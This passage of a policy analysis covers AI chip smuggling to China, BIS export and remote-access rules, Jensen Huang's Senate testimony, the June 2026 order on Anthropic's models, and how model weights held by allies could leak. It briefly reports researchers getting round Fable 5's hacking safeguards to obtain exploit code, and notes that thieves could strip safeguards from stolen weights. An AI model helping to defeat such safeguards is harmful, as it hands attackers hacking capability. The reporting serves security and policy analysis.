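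The universities paid about $30,000 a chip. At that price the 50 shipments would contain around 450 chips, a tiny fraction of the other estimates. Kondi counted only chips that documents named, and considers the findings almost certainly an undercount. They are more useful for identifying smuggling routes and some of the buyers.

Smuggling may have become less attractive since January 2026. That month, under a rule in the Federal Register, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell China the H200 and weaker chips case by case, after generally refusing them before. The change did not cover the newer B200, which by 2025 was one of the chips that smugglers' customers wanted most.

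### Chinese buyers outside China

A sale can break American rules even if the chips never go to China. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the buyer is. For example, an exporter needs a license to sell these chips to a Chinese internet company's Malaysian subsidiary, even if they will stay in a data center in Malaysia.

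The requirement dated from November 2023. In January 2025 BIS moved part of it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, but four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, this left many companies confused about what still applied. BIS's guidance clarified that the older requirement had been in force throughout. BIS also referred companies to its procedure for self-reporting violations, but let genuine data-center operators keep using chips they already had.

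Exporters now have to find out who owns their customers, and owners can restructure a company on paper. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations uses *New York Times* reporting to describe the case of Megaspeed in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. In November 2023, about three weeks after Washington tightened the controls, ownership of Megaspeed passed to a new Singapore company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, yet went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers needed no license to sell to it because on paper it was a Singapore company.

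The timing and the lack of money should have prompted questions, but they do not prove that anyone in China controlled Megaspeed. Kondi said only that its ultimate owners may have Chinese ties.

McGuire also points to a gap in the export rules, which do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. Nvidia's customers can therefore sell chips without a license to Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres was one of Megaspeed's main suppliers.

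### Renting chips instead of smuggling them

Chinese companies can also rent remote access to chips in another country, which involves no onward transfer of hardware. Epoch AI's estimate excludes this use. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed such rentals if the customer was not blacklisted and did not use the chips for a prohibited purpose.

Renting chips can be nearly as good as owning them for a company that wants to train an AI model. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build models on Nvidia chips in local data centers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Fortune (2025). They planned to take the finished models back to China. Unlike an owner, however, a renter loses access if the data center or its government cuts it off.

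The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, restricts the rental of advanced chips to companies with a Chinese parent. Exporters need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to such companies. The same applies if a data center starts renting to them after it has received the chips. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or face export restrictions. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

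The limit for one data center, or several linked ones, is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That is far too few to train a leading model, but a Chinese company could try to rent just under the limit at several data centers that are not linked. It could also use a front company, as smugglers do.

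The rule applies wherever a data center is, so it appears to close the gap that critics found in July's exemptions for the UAE. But it does not stop other companies from running Chinese models on American chips. At least 16 providers headquartered outside China offer the latest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Bresnick.

### The Senate hearing of December 3, 2026

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips to China. It was the first time he had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said the diversion happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The challenge of knowing your end users is a real problem."

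The hearing did not establish how many chips had gone to China. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received, and McGuire called Huang's answers "evasive and noncommittal". Huang said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies that bought from Nvidia kept supplying Megaspeed.

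Nvidia maintains that it has complied with the law. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or would later do so. He also said he had not thought Megaspeed was diverting chips. These statements are about what he and the company believed, so they could be true even if Nvidia missed clear warning signs. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

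Senators also questioned Huang about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He said he had never given her confidential information and had not thought she was a spy. The hearing did not establish whether the relationship led Nvidia to examine Megaspeed less strictly than other customers.

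Nvidia's main technical remedy is Fleet Intelligence, a system meant to verify the identity and location of chips after they leave its direct customers. It could make dummy servers less useful, since a dummy with a sticker on it cannot respond as a working chip does. Huang acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept the system. Those diverting chips have the most reason to refuse it. Nvidia has also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence.

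### Who decided, and who enforced the rules

The defendants in the prosecutions described here are executives, brokers and contractors. Prosecutors do not accuse any allied or partner government of deciding to send chips to China. The cases therefore resemble Toshiba's sale of milling machines more than Israel's arms exports, but some of the accused were on the American side. Liaw is an American citizen who sat on Super Micro's board, and two of the three people charged in the Thailand case are American citizens. A promise from the Malaysian or Thai government not to pass on chips would have done little to restrain them.

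Host governments have enforced the rules unevenly. In February 2025 Singapore's police arrested three men for illegally selling servers with Nvidia chips that were later re-exported to Malaysia, according to the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii. In March Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said he had formed a task force to tighten control over Nvidia chips after the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment, Fortune (2025) reported. When the story about the engineers with hard drives appeared that June, Malaysia's trade ministry looked into whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over an alleged AI server export scheme in August 2026, according to *Super Micro (NASDAQ: SMCI) Stock Price Slides* (Prior, 2026).

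It is understandable that Malaysia acted after American pressure or press reports, because the chip controls are American law and data centers bring Malaysia investment regardless of who rents them. The United States was also inconsistent, leaving its own worldwide licensing system unenforced for 18 months before formally withdrawing it.

The November rule gives these governments a stronger reason to act. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions and a lower export status for countries that tolerate evasion. Washington put Singapore on the list because it judged the risk of diversion there too high, even though Singapore had arrested suspects almost two years earlier.

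## How model weights could pass from an ally to a third country

Model weights can reach a rival through an ally only if someone in the allied country holds a copy and that copy then leaves the country. Remote access to a model does not provide a copy of its weights.

There is no publicly known case of closed American weights passing through an ally to a third country. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft of any kind as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that no theft had happened, because copying weights leaves the originals in place and a thief has no reason to announce it. Without known cases, any estimate of the risk has to rest on where weights are kept and on what happened to other technologies.

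### How an ally might come to hold weights

Model weights would most likely pass from an ally to a third country through a data center. A developer can put a copy of the weights on local computers to serve a region quickly, or to satisfy customers who want their data kept in their own country.

The largest such project in a partner country is the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 leads the project, and its American partners include OpenAI and Oracle. The first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the first phase would eventually be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources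 say* (2026). Running closed models in Abu Dhabi would require storing their weights there.

After Iranian attacks on the Gulf in 2026, Emirati officials began planning to spread the later phases over several sites and perhaps to put the most sensitive data inside mountains. This would make the system harder to destroy with missiles. It could also mean more copies of the weights to guard, because each site that runs a model needs its own copy.

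Plans in Europe are smaller. OpenAI said it would work with the German software company SAP and with Microsoft to bring its models to German public employees starting in 2026. The service would run on Delos Cloud, an SAP business that uses Microsoft's technology. If the models ran on Delos's own machines, a German company would control computers that held American weights.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* argues that the risk depends partly on whether an American or a foreign cloud company runs the site and on what the site does. A data center that only answers customers' questions needs the weights of finished models, while one that trains new models also holds unreleased versions and many of the developer's techniques. Even if Americans run the building, the host country's courts, police and intelligence services have powers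 there that a developer cannot simply refuse. Brookings also warns that host governments could gain leverage over the United States if much of the American AI industry depended on sites abroad, because moving them would be expensive.

A developer could also supply a copy directly to an allied government. Those governments gained a strong reason to want one in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licenses before letting foreigners use its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski expect few countries to be able to train leading models themselves, since the cost grows two to three and a half times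 each year. They recommend that smaller countries aim instead to control the computers on which models run. To run a closed American model on computers it controlled, a government would need the weights. The license requirement may therefore have increased foreign demand for copies.

Third, the ally itself could steal the weights. Friendly governments spy on the United States, as Israel did through Jonathan Pollard, and a country that has just lost access to the best models has more reason to steal them. There is no public evidence that any ally has stolen weights.

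### How the weights might leave

An allied government could decide to pass the weights on. Selling them for cash would be less attractive than selling missiles, because the buyer could make unlimited copies and resell them, so the seller might find only one customer willing to pay a high price. More plausibly, the government might trade them for intelligence, weapons or a political concession that it could not buy.

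Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organization RAND, that a thief without the computing power to use a stolen training technique might sell or transfer it to someone with enough. The same reasoning applies to model weights, since an ally with few chips could gain more by trading a model than by running it.

A company or an employee could also release the weights without the government's knowledge. A similar leak has already happened to the French developer Mistral. In January 2024, a model called "Miqu" appeared on the internet forum 4chan. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leaked copy was quantized, which means its numbers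 were rounded to make the file smaller. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it still beat every model except GPT-4 on one benchmark.

The Miqu leak shows that a developer's control over its weights can depend on its customers' staff, but it is not a case of onward transfer through an ally. Mistral described the model as an old one built on Llama 2, whose weights the American company Meta had already published. There is also no sign that a foreign government was involved. The copy carried a watermark, a pattern that can help a developer recognize its own model, whereas investigators of the Patriot allegation had no such mark to look for.

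Finally, a rival could break in, and it would have reason to look for the least protected copy, which might be abroad. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) point out that American and Chinese companies often rent space in the same buildings, especially in Southeast Asia, and that landlords rarely advertise who the other tenants are. Shared buildings make up more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers. Shah and Feldman argue that tampering is much easier overseas, where oversight is weaker and American regulators have no jurisdiction.

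Their argument applies mostly to smaller installations. By their figures, shared buildings hold only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, and developers are building some of their largest sites for themselves. American sites aren't necessarily safer. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study in which the consulting firm Gladstone AI concluded that even the most advanced data centers then under construction were likely vulnerable.

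The known thefts of other AI secrets also took place at American companies. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) lists several. In 2023 an intruder stole information about how OpenAI develops its technology from the company's internal communications. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, who had taken confidential files, many about AI chips, while working at Google. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading developers. None of these thefts required an ally, but the Mercor breach shows that thieves can take about as much data as a leading model contains, which Toner puts at several terabytes.

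### Weights compared with weapons

Copying a weapon takes years, and China had to assemble Python missiles from Israeli parts before it could make its own. Model weights are a file, so copying them takes only as long as transferring that file. For example, a model with one trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would transfer it in a little over 13 minutes.

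Larger models take longer to transfer. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would take about 37 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. A busy or restricted connection would be slower. At a hundredth of that speed, a one-terabyte file would take about 22 hours, which gives a security team a better chance to notice the transfer.

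Even 22 hours leaves governments no time to negotiate. In the Phalcon dispute, Washington had months to press Israel while the aircraft was still there and its radar could be removed. An American official who learned of a planned transfer of weights would have to act almost at once, because afterward nobody could prove that the recipient had deleted every copy.

Weapons also tie the buyer to the seller because they need spare parts and repairs. That need led to a second dispute over the Harpy drones years after Israel had sold them. Model weights do not wear out, so a recipient could keep using them without the developer's help, though it would miss later improvements. The chips that run the model do break down and need replacing, so any continuing American influence would have to come through hardware.

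### How much know-how the recipient needs

Stolen weapon designs often help less than expected. Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that military technology has become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but China, they write, has struggled to bring its fighter jets up to the American standard.

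Copying a complex system is difficult because many small problems appear when engineers put it together. An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of software with 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a fighter's software would contain 5,900 defects per million lines. A country that has stolen the drawings still has to find and fix its own mistakes, without the original engineers' experience. This fits the history of the J-10, for which China reportedly had Israeli help but still looked to Russia for engines.

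The argument is much weaker for weights. An exact copy of a model works as well on the recipient's computers as on the developer's if the recipient sets it up properly. Toner notes that a thief gets the model's abilities without needing the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a weight file an "immediate, deployable capability".

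Running a very large model efficiently takes skilled engineers. Chinese companies that build models of almost 3 trillion parameters plainly have them, but a smaller country might not.

Having a model's weights also does not give a country the knowledge to train the next model. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, makes the same distinction for chip-making machines, which are hard to build from stolen designs and harder to keep running without decades of experience. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore still applies to a country that wants to become a leading developer by theft. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some training techniques more valuable than any single model, though they add that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

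A recipient of a stolen model could also remove many of the limits on what the model will do and distribute the result, because those limits are part of the weights, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Israel said it sold export versions of its missiles without certain American parts, but a government that passed on a copy of the full weights would give away everything the developer had put into them.

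### Hardware and time

One limit on what a recipient can do with weights is its supply of chips. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run leading models. Most third countries therefore could not make much use of a stolen model, or at least could not run it for many people at once.

This is less of an obstacle for China, the third country that worries American officials most. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a one-terabyte model. Chinese universities paid about $30,000 for each restricted chip, so 13 would cost about $400,000. Serving many users would take far more chips, but an intelligence agency that wanted a model for finding weaknesses in software would not need to serve the public. Epoch AI estimates that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled into China.

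A shortage of chips makes it harder to earn money from stolen weights. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a country such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices if it sold access to a stolen model, because it lacks the computing infrastructure. Selling access would also reveal the theft. A thief is therefore more likely to use the model privately or pass it on to someone with more chips.

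The other limit is time. Lohn told a congressional commission in April 2026 that Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the leading American ones. If that gap is typical, a stolen American model gives China an advance of roughly six months, minus the time the file takes to arrive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, reaching the same level takes one-eighth as much computing power after two years. Weapons age far more slowly. China bought the Harpy in the 1990s, and a Chinese company was still advertising a very similar drone in 2017.

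*AI Security Priorities* warns that thieves could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That is hard to reconcile with a general lead of half a year. The warning would be more accurate if a developer kept its best model to itself for a long time, or if the lead in one important ability were much larger than the average lead.

There is some evidence that the best closed models have a larger lead in hacking. British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 on 41 known software flaws in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to see what the models could do. The comparison is therefore a less fair guide to the models that ordinary customers use, but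 it is more relevant to theft, because a thief could also run the weights without those safeguards.

Withholding a model can also make it more worth stealing. Lohn gave the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which was not generally available in April 2026, so China could not test it as a customer. But he described China's motives as mixed, because its government blocks American AI services, favors domestic suppliers and fears that a foreign model might contain hidden triggers. That fear would be especially strong if the weights came through a U.S. ally.

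### How much risk would allied copies add?

Every new holder of the weights is another place they could leak from. A simple calculation, using assumed figures rather than estimates, illustrates how the risks combine.

Suppose ten holders in allied countries each have a 2 percent chance of losing a model's weights to a particular rival while the model is still worth having. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten keep the weights safe is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent. The chance of at least one loss is therefore about 18 percent.

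The rival could also steal the weights directly from the developer. If it has a 30 percent chance of doing so, there is about a 57 percent chance (0.70 × 0.82) that it fails against both the developer and every ally, and a 43 percent chance that it gets the weights. The allied copies therefore add about 13 points to the original 30. They add less than 18 because the rival would sometimes have stolen the weights from the developer anyway.

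The risk added by allied copies depends heavily on how secure the developer is. They would add only about 5 percentage points if the chance of direct theft were 70 percent, but about 17 if it were 5 percent. Better security at American companies would reduce the total risk but make the allied copies a larger part of it.

The assumption that the ten holders' risks are independent is doubtful, because the holders may use the same software or contractor, so that one weakness exposes them all. If half of each holder's 2 percent risk comes from such a shared weakness, the chance that at least one holder loses the weights is lower than it would be with independent risks, because losses would more often happen together.

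The rival's skill also affects the risk of theft from both the developer and the allied holders. A rival that can break into an American company can probably break into a German or Emirati one. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong rival has a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights from the developer and a 3.5 percent chance of stealing them from each allied holder. For a weak rival, the chances are 10 percent and 0.5 percent. The averages are still 30 and 2 percent, but the allied copies add less to the overall risk, because a strong rival, which is more likely to succeed against the allies, would often get the weights from the developer anyway.

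A third link works in the opposite direction, because a rival that fails to get the weights from the developer may turn to the allies and try harder. If that doubled each holder's risk from 2 to 4 percent, the allied copies would add much more risk.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one loss by an ally | Points added to the 30% direct risk |
|---|---|---|
| All risks independent | 18% | 13 |
| Half of each holder's risk shared with the others | 10% | 7 |
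| All ten holders fail together or not at all | 2% | 1 |
| Rival may be strong or weak | 17% | 10 |
| Rival tries harder after failing against the developer | 34% after that failure | 23 |

The same 2 percent and 30 percent can therefore add anywhere from 1 to 23 points. The last case deserves more attention than the simple calculation alone would justify, because spies choose their targets rather than attacking ten sites at random.

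It also matters which holder is weak. If nine of the ten holders each had a 1 percent risk of losing the weights and the tenth had an 11 percent risk, the chance of at least one loss would be about 19 percent, almost the same as before. Bringing the tenth holder up to the standard of the others would cut that chance to less than 10 percent.

The calculation leaves out distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a better model's answers. This requires neither the weights nor an ally. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of doing this to American models since at least late 2024, and describes it as the core of their development strategy. Toner, however, had said in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies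 kept up, and pointed out that it cannot reproduce a whole model. Still, the more a rival learns by distillation, the less it gains from obtaining the weights, through an ally or otherwise.

### Would an ally keep stolen weights to itself?

Past weapons transfers may be a poor guide to what an ally would do with stolen model weights. Most involved companies selling, for profit, technology that the United States had supplied openly or that the ally had made itself. Unlike Israel's arms makers, an intelligence service that had secretly stolen a model would not depend on foreign customers.

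The service would also have good reasons to keep the theft secret. Offering the weights to another country would reveal the theft to that country, which could then threaten to expose it. If Washington found out, the ally might lose arms, aid and access to later models, which would be worth far more than any price the weights were likely to bring. The service would also give up an advantage. If it used the model to look for flaws in other countries' software, the country that received the weights might find the same flaws and use them first, or fix them in its own systems.

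This is a convincing argument against one route, a government deliberately passing on stolen weights. It doesn't apply to weights that the ally holds lawfully, since passing those on would not reveal an earlier theft. Governments also sometimes trade even when they have to do it secretly, as Israel did when it sold arms to China. But Israel's ministers expected Washington not to object, and no ally could expect that if it passed on stolen weights.

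Barter might still tempt a government that would refuse money. Nobody has proved the alleged trades of Pollard's documents for Jewish emigrants or of Patriot technology for Chinese missile data. The allegations do suggest that an ally might take the risk for something it badly wants, usually something that affects its security and that only the rival can provide. The temptation could be stronger with weights, because a model that is worth a great deal this year may be worth little the next.

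The objection is weakest when someone other than the government decides to pass the technology on. Toshiba Machine sold restricted equipment to the Soviet Union despite Japan's commitments, and Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets atomic secrets despite Britain's interest in protecting them. Fewer people would probably have access to a stolen copy of a model than to a commercial one, which lowers the chance that one of them is a spy. But secrecy can also make a spy harder to catch. The model's developer could not monitor the stolen copy, and an ally that discovered a leak could not warn Washington without admitting the original theft.

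In the earlier illustration, each of ten independent holders had a 2 percent risk of losing the weights. If deliberate transfers made up half of that risk, and the desire for secrecy prevented all of them, the chance of at least one loss would fall from 18 percent to about 10 percent. The remaining risk would come from employees and break-ins, and a promise from the allied government would do little to reduce it unless the government also paid for better security.

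## Rules and safeguards for models used in allied countries

The United States has no export rule specific to model weights. It adopted one in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026. Between those dates, the Commerce Department used a single letter to cut off all foreign users' access to two American models, including those in allied countries.

### The Diffusion Rule's control on weights

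The AI Diffusion Rule created a new control category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As the law firm King & Spalding explained, the category excluded smaller closed models and all models with published weights. An H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. Training at 40 percent of that speed, 30,000 H100s would need a little over three months to reach the threshold.

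Above the threshold, a company needed a license to send weights abroad, to pass them from one foreign country to another, or to give them to someone else in the same country. An exception covered companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. An American developer could therefore have put a copy in its own German data center without applying for a license, but the weights would still have been subject to American law there.

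The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also covered some model weights that had never been in the United States. Weights produced abroad could fall under American jurisdiction if the model was trained on advanced chips made with American technology.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, a legal decision from May 2026, GAO concluded that the rule would remain in effect until the department formally repealed it. The department did so on November 19, 2026, and Morrison Foerster lists the category for model weights among the parts it removed. The provision on weights produced abroad depended on that category, so it no longer covers anything.

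American-made model weights probably still fall under the general export rules on prohibited users and uses. The Commerce Department can also require an individual company to get a license for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without a public rulemaking.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

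On June 12, 2026, at 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use two of its models. The order made no exception for allies or for Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it was switching off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

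Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might gain access to the models, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This diversion risk differed from the one in the Israeli cases. No ally had received the weights and might pass them on, and no public account of the letter mentions an allied user who had helped China or Russia.

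Anthropic disputed the evidence. In its later tests, several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. The company had an interest in reporting these results, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

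On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had considered "diversion risks" and that he found the safeguards sufficient. The organizations were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), but their foreign employees could also use the model. Allied governments' cybersecurity staff therefore lacked the access given to foreign engineers at listed companies.

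Lutnick lifted the order entirely on June 30. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but the company was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more American and foreign partners. Ten days after lifting the order, the Commerce Department exempted the Emirati government from license requirements for advanced AI chips.

The June 30 letter also has conditions. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Another cutoff might affect fewer people, because Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' nationality, the law firm HSF Kramer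 notes. The company could then block foreigners, including those from allied countries, and keep serving Americans.

### Is using a model an export?

Export law traditionally covers things that move, such as a machine, a blueprint or a computer file. A person in Paris who queries a model on an American server receives only an answer. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

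BIS had long advised companies that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, provided the users could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. The law-firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the related position on rented computing power to 2009.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June order departed from this in two ways. It treated the model itself as a controlled item, where the Diffusion Rule had covered only weights, and it treated access over a network as an export. The government relied on its powers to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and to require a license where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries,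 such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers against every foreigner.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned the order in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the law requires before it designates an emerging technology, and whether other models, including ones with published weights, had the same abilities.

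A bill then pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have that authority. The bill is some evidence of this, but not proof, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers that an agency already claims.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the order struck down (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The firm represented Legion, so its criticism of the order is not neutral. No judge ruled on the order, and the department could try the same approach again.

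November's rule on remote access to chips does not settle the question either, because it does not regulate who may use an American model. The legal case against the June order looks fairly strong on access. A control on weights would have a stronger legal basis, because sending weights abroad means sending a file.

### How allied governments reacted

Allied leaders mostly discussed their own dependence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on June 14 that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron of France said his country would not buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". Macron also had a commercial reason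 to say this, because France has its own AI developer, Mistral.

Europe cannot easily act on the threat. Clemens Fuest, president of the ifo Institute for economic research in Germany, said Europe has less than 5 percent of the world's AI infrastructure, while the United States has 75 percent. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that by early July the European Commission was again asking for access to Mythos, although it could already use a cybersecurity model from OpenAI.

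### Keeping the weights at home

The simplest safeguard is to give allies remote access and keep every copy of the weights in the United States. Because allied data centers then hold no weights, no minister, employee or intruder can take them from there. Someone could still steal the weights from the developer, and a user can still train another model on the answers.

Remote access also lets the developer filter requests and watch for misuse, which it could not do once a rival had the weights. These filters have had more public testing than any other safeguard discussed here. American and British government evaluators and private firms spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. They found no method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, but Amazon's researchers found a narrow one within days. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks that technique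 more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests.

The drawback of remote access for allies, as Macron described, is that whoever controls the server can cut off the service. An army also might not want to depend on an undersea cable in wartime. Some allies will therefore keep asking for copies of the weights, and a developer that agrees has to protect them abroad.

### Protecting a copy abroad

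RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five levels of security. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and dishonest insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. A copy of a model's weights that China badly wants would need something close to level 5. The report also recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, which becomes harder with each additional ally that receives one.

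Encrypted hardware is meant to stop people at the site from reading a model's weights. The weights are stored in an encrypted file and the developer keeps the key, so the file would be useless to someone who stole the disks. Before releasing the key, the developer's system requires a signed message from the server proving that its chips are genuine and are running approved software. The server then decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the machine.

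The protection is weaker against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted the secret keys that the server uses to prove it is genuine. They could then use the keys to fake the proof that a machine with Nvidia chips was running in protected mode, so a developer might send its decryption key to an unprotected machine. The attack requires physical access, which a host government or a local operator has.

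Encryption works best when the developer controls the staff and buildings. Its own guards and technicians can keep local contractors away from the machines. They cannot stop the host country's police from entering with a court order, but they could shut down the servers and withhold the key, leaving the police with encrypted disks. Using American staff does not rule out spying either, since one of Google's own engineers stole files from the company.

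Limiting how fast a site can send data makes a model harder to steal over the network. At 10 megabits per second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days, yet the connection could still carry text to about 6,000 users at once, if each received 50 word fragments a second. A site with 600,000 such users would need 100 times the capacity, and the same theft would take a little over two hours. The limit therefore protects a small government installation much better than a national data center. It does not stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the model also needs to be encrypted.

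Each of these measures covers a gap left by another, but apparently no one has published a test of them together against a host government determined to get the weights.

### Audits, promises and penalties

Audit rights help detect leaks and may deter them. Microsoft obtained such rights over G42's use of its technology. But auditors who only confirm that the weights are still there would repeat the mistake of the Patriot inspection. Auditors also need records of who requested the decryption key, who entered the building and how much data left it. They should collect these records themselves, because the people in the Super Micro case allegedly fooled inspectors with dummy servers and moved serial numbers.

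A developer could also give each ally a slightly different copy, making it possible to trace a leaked copy to the ally that received it. Mistral's watermark shows that marking a model is practical. But the mark helps only if someone finds the leaked copy, and an intelligence service that used the copy privately might never reveal it.

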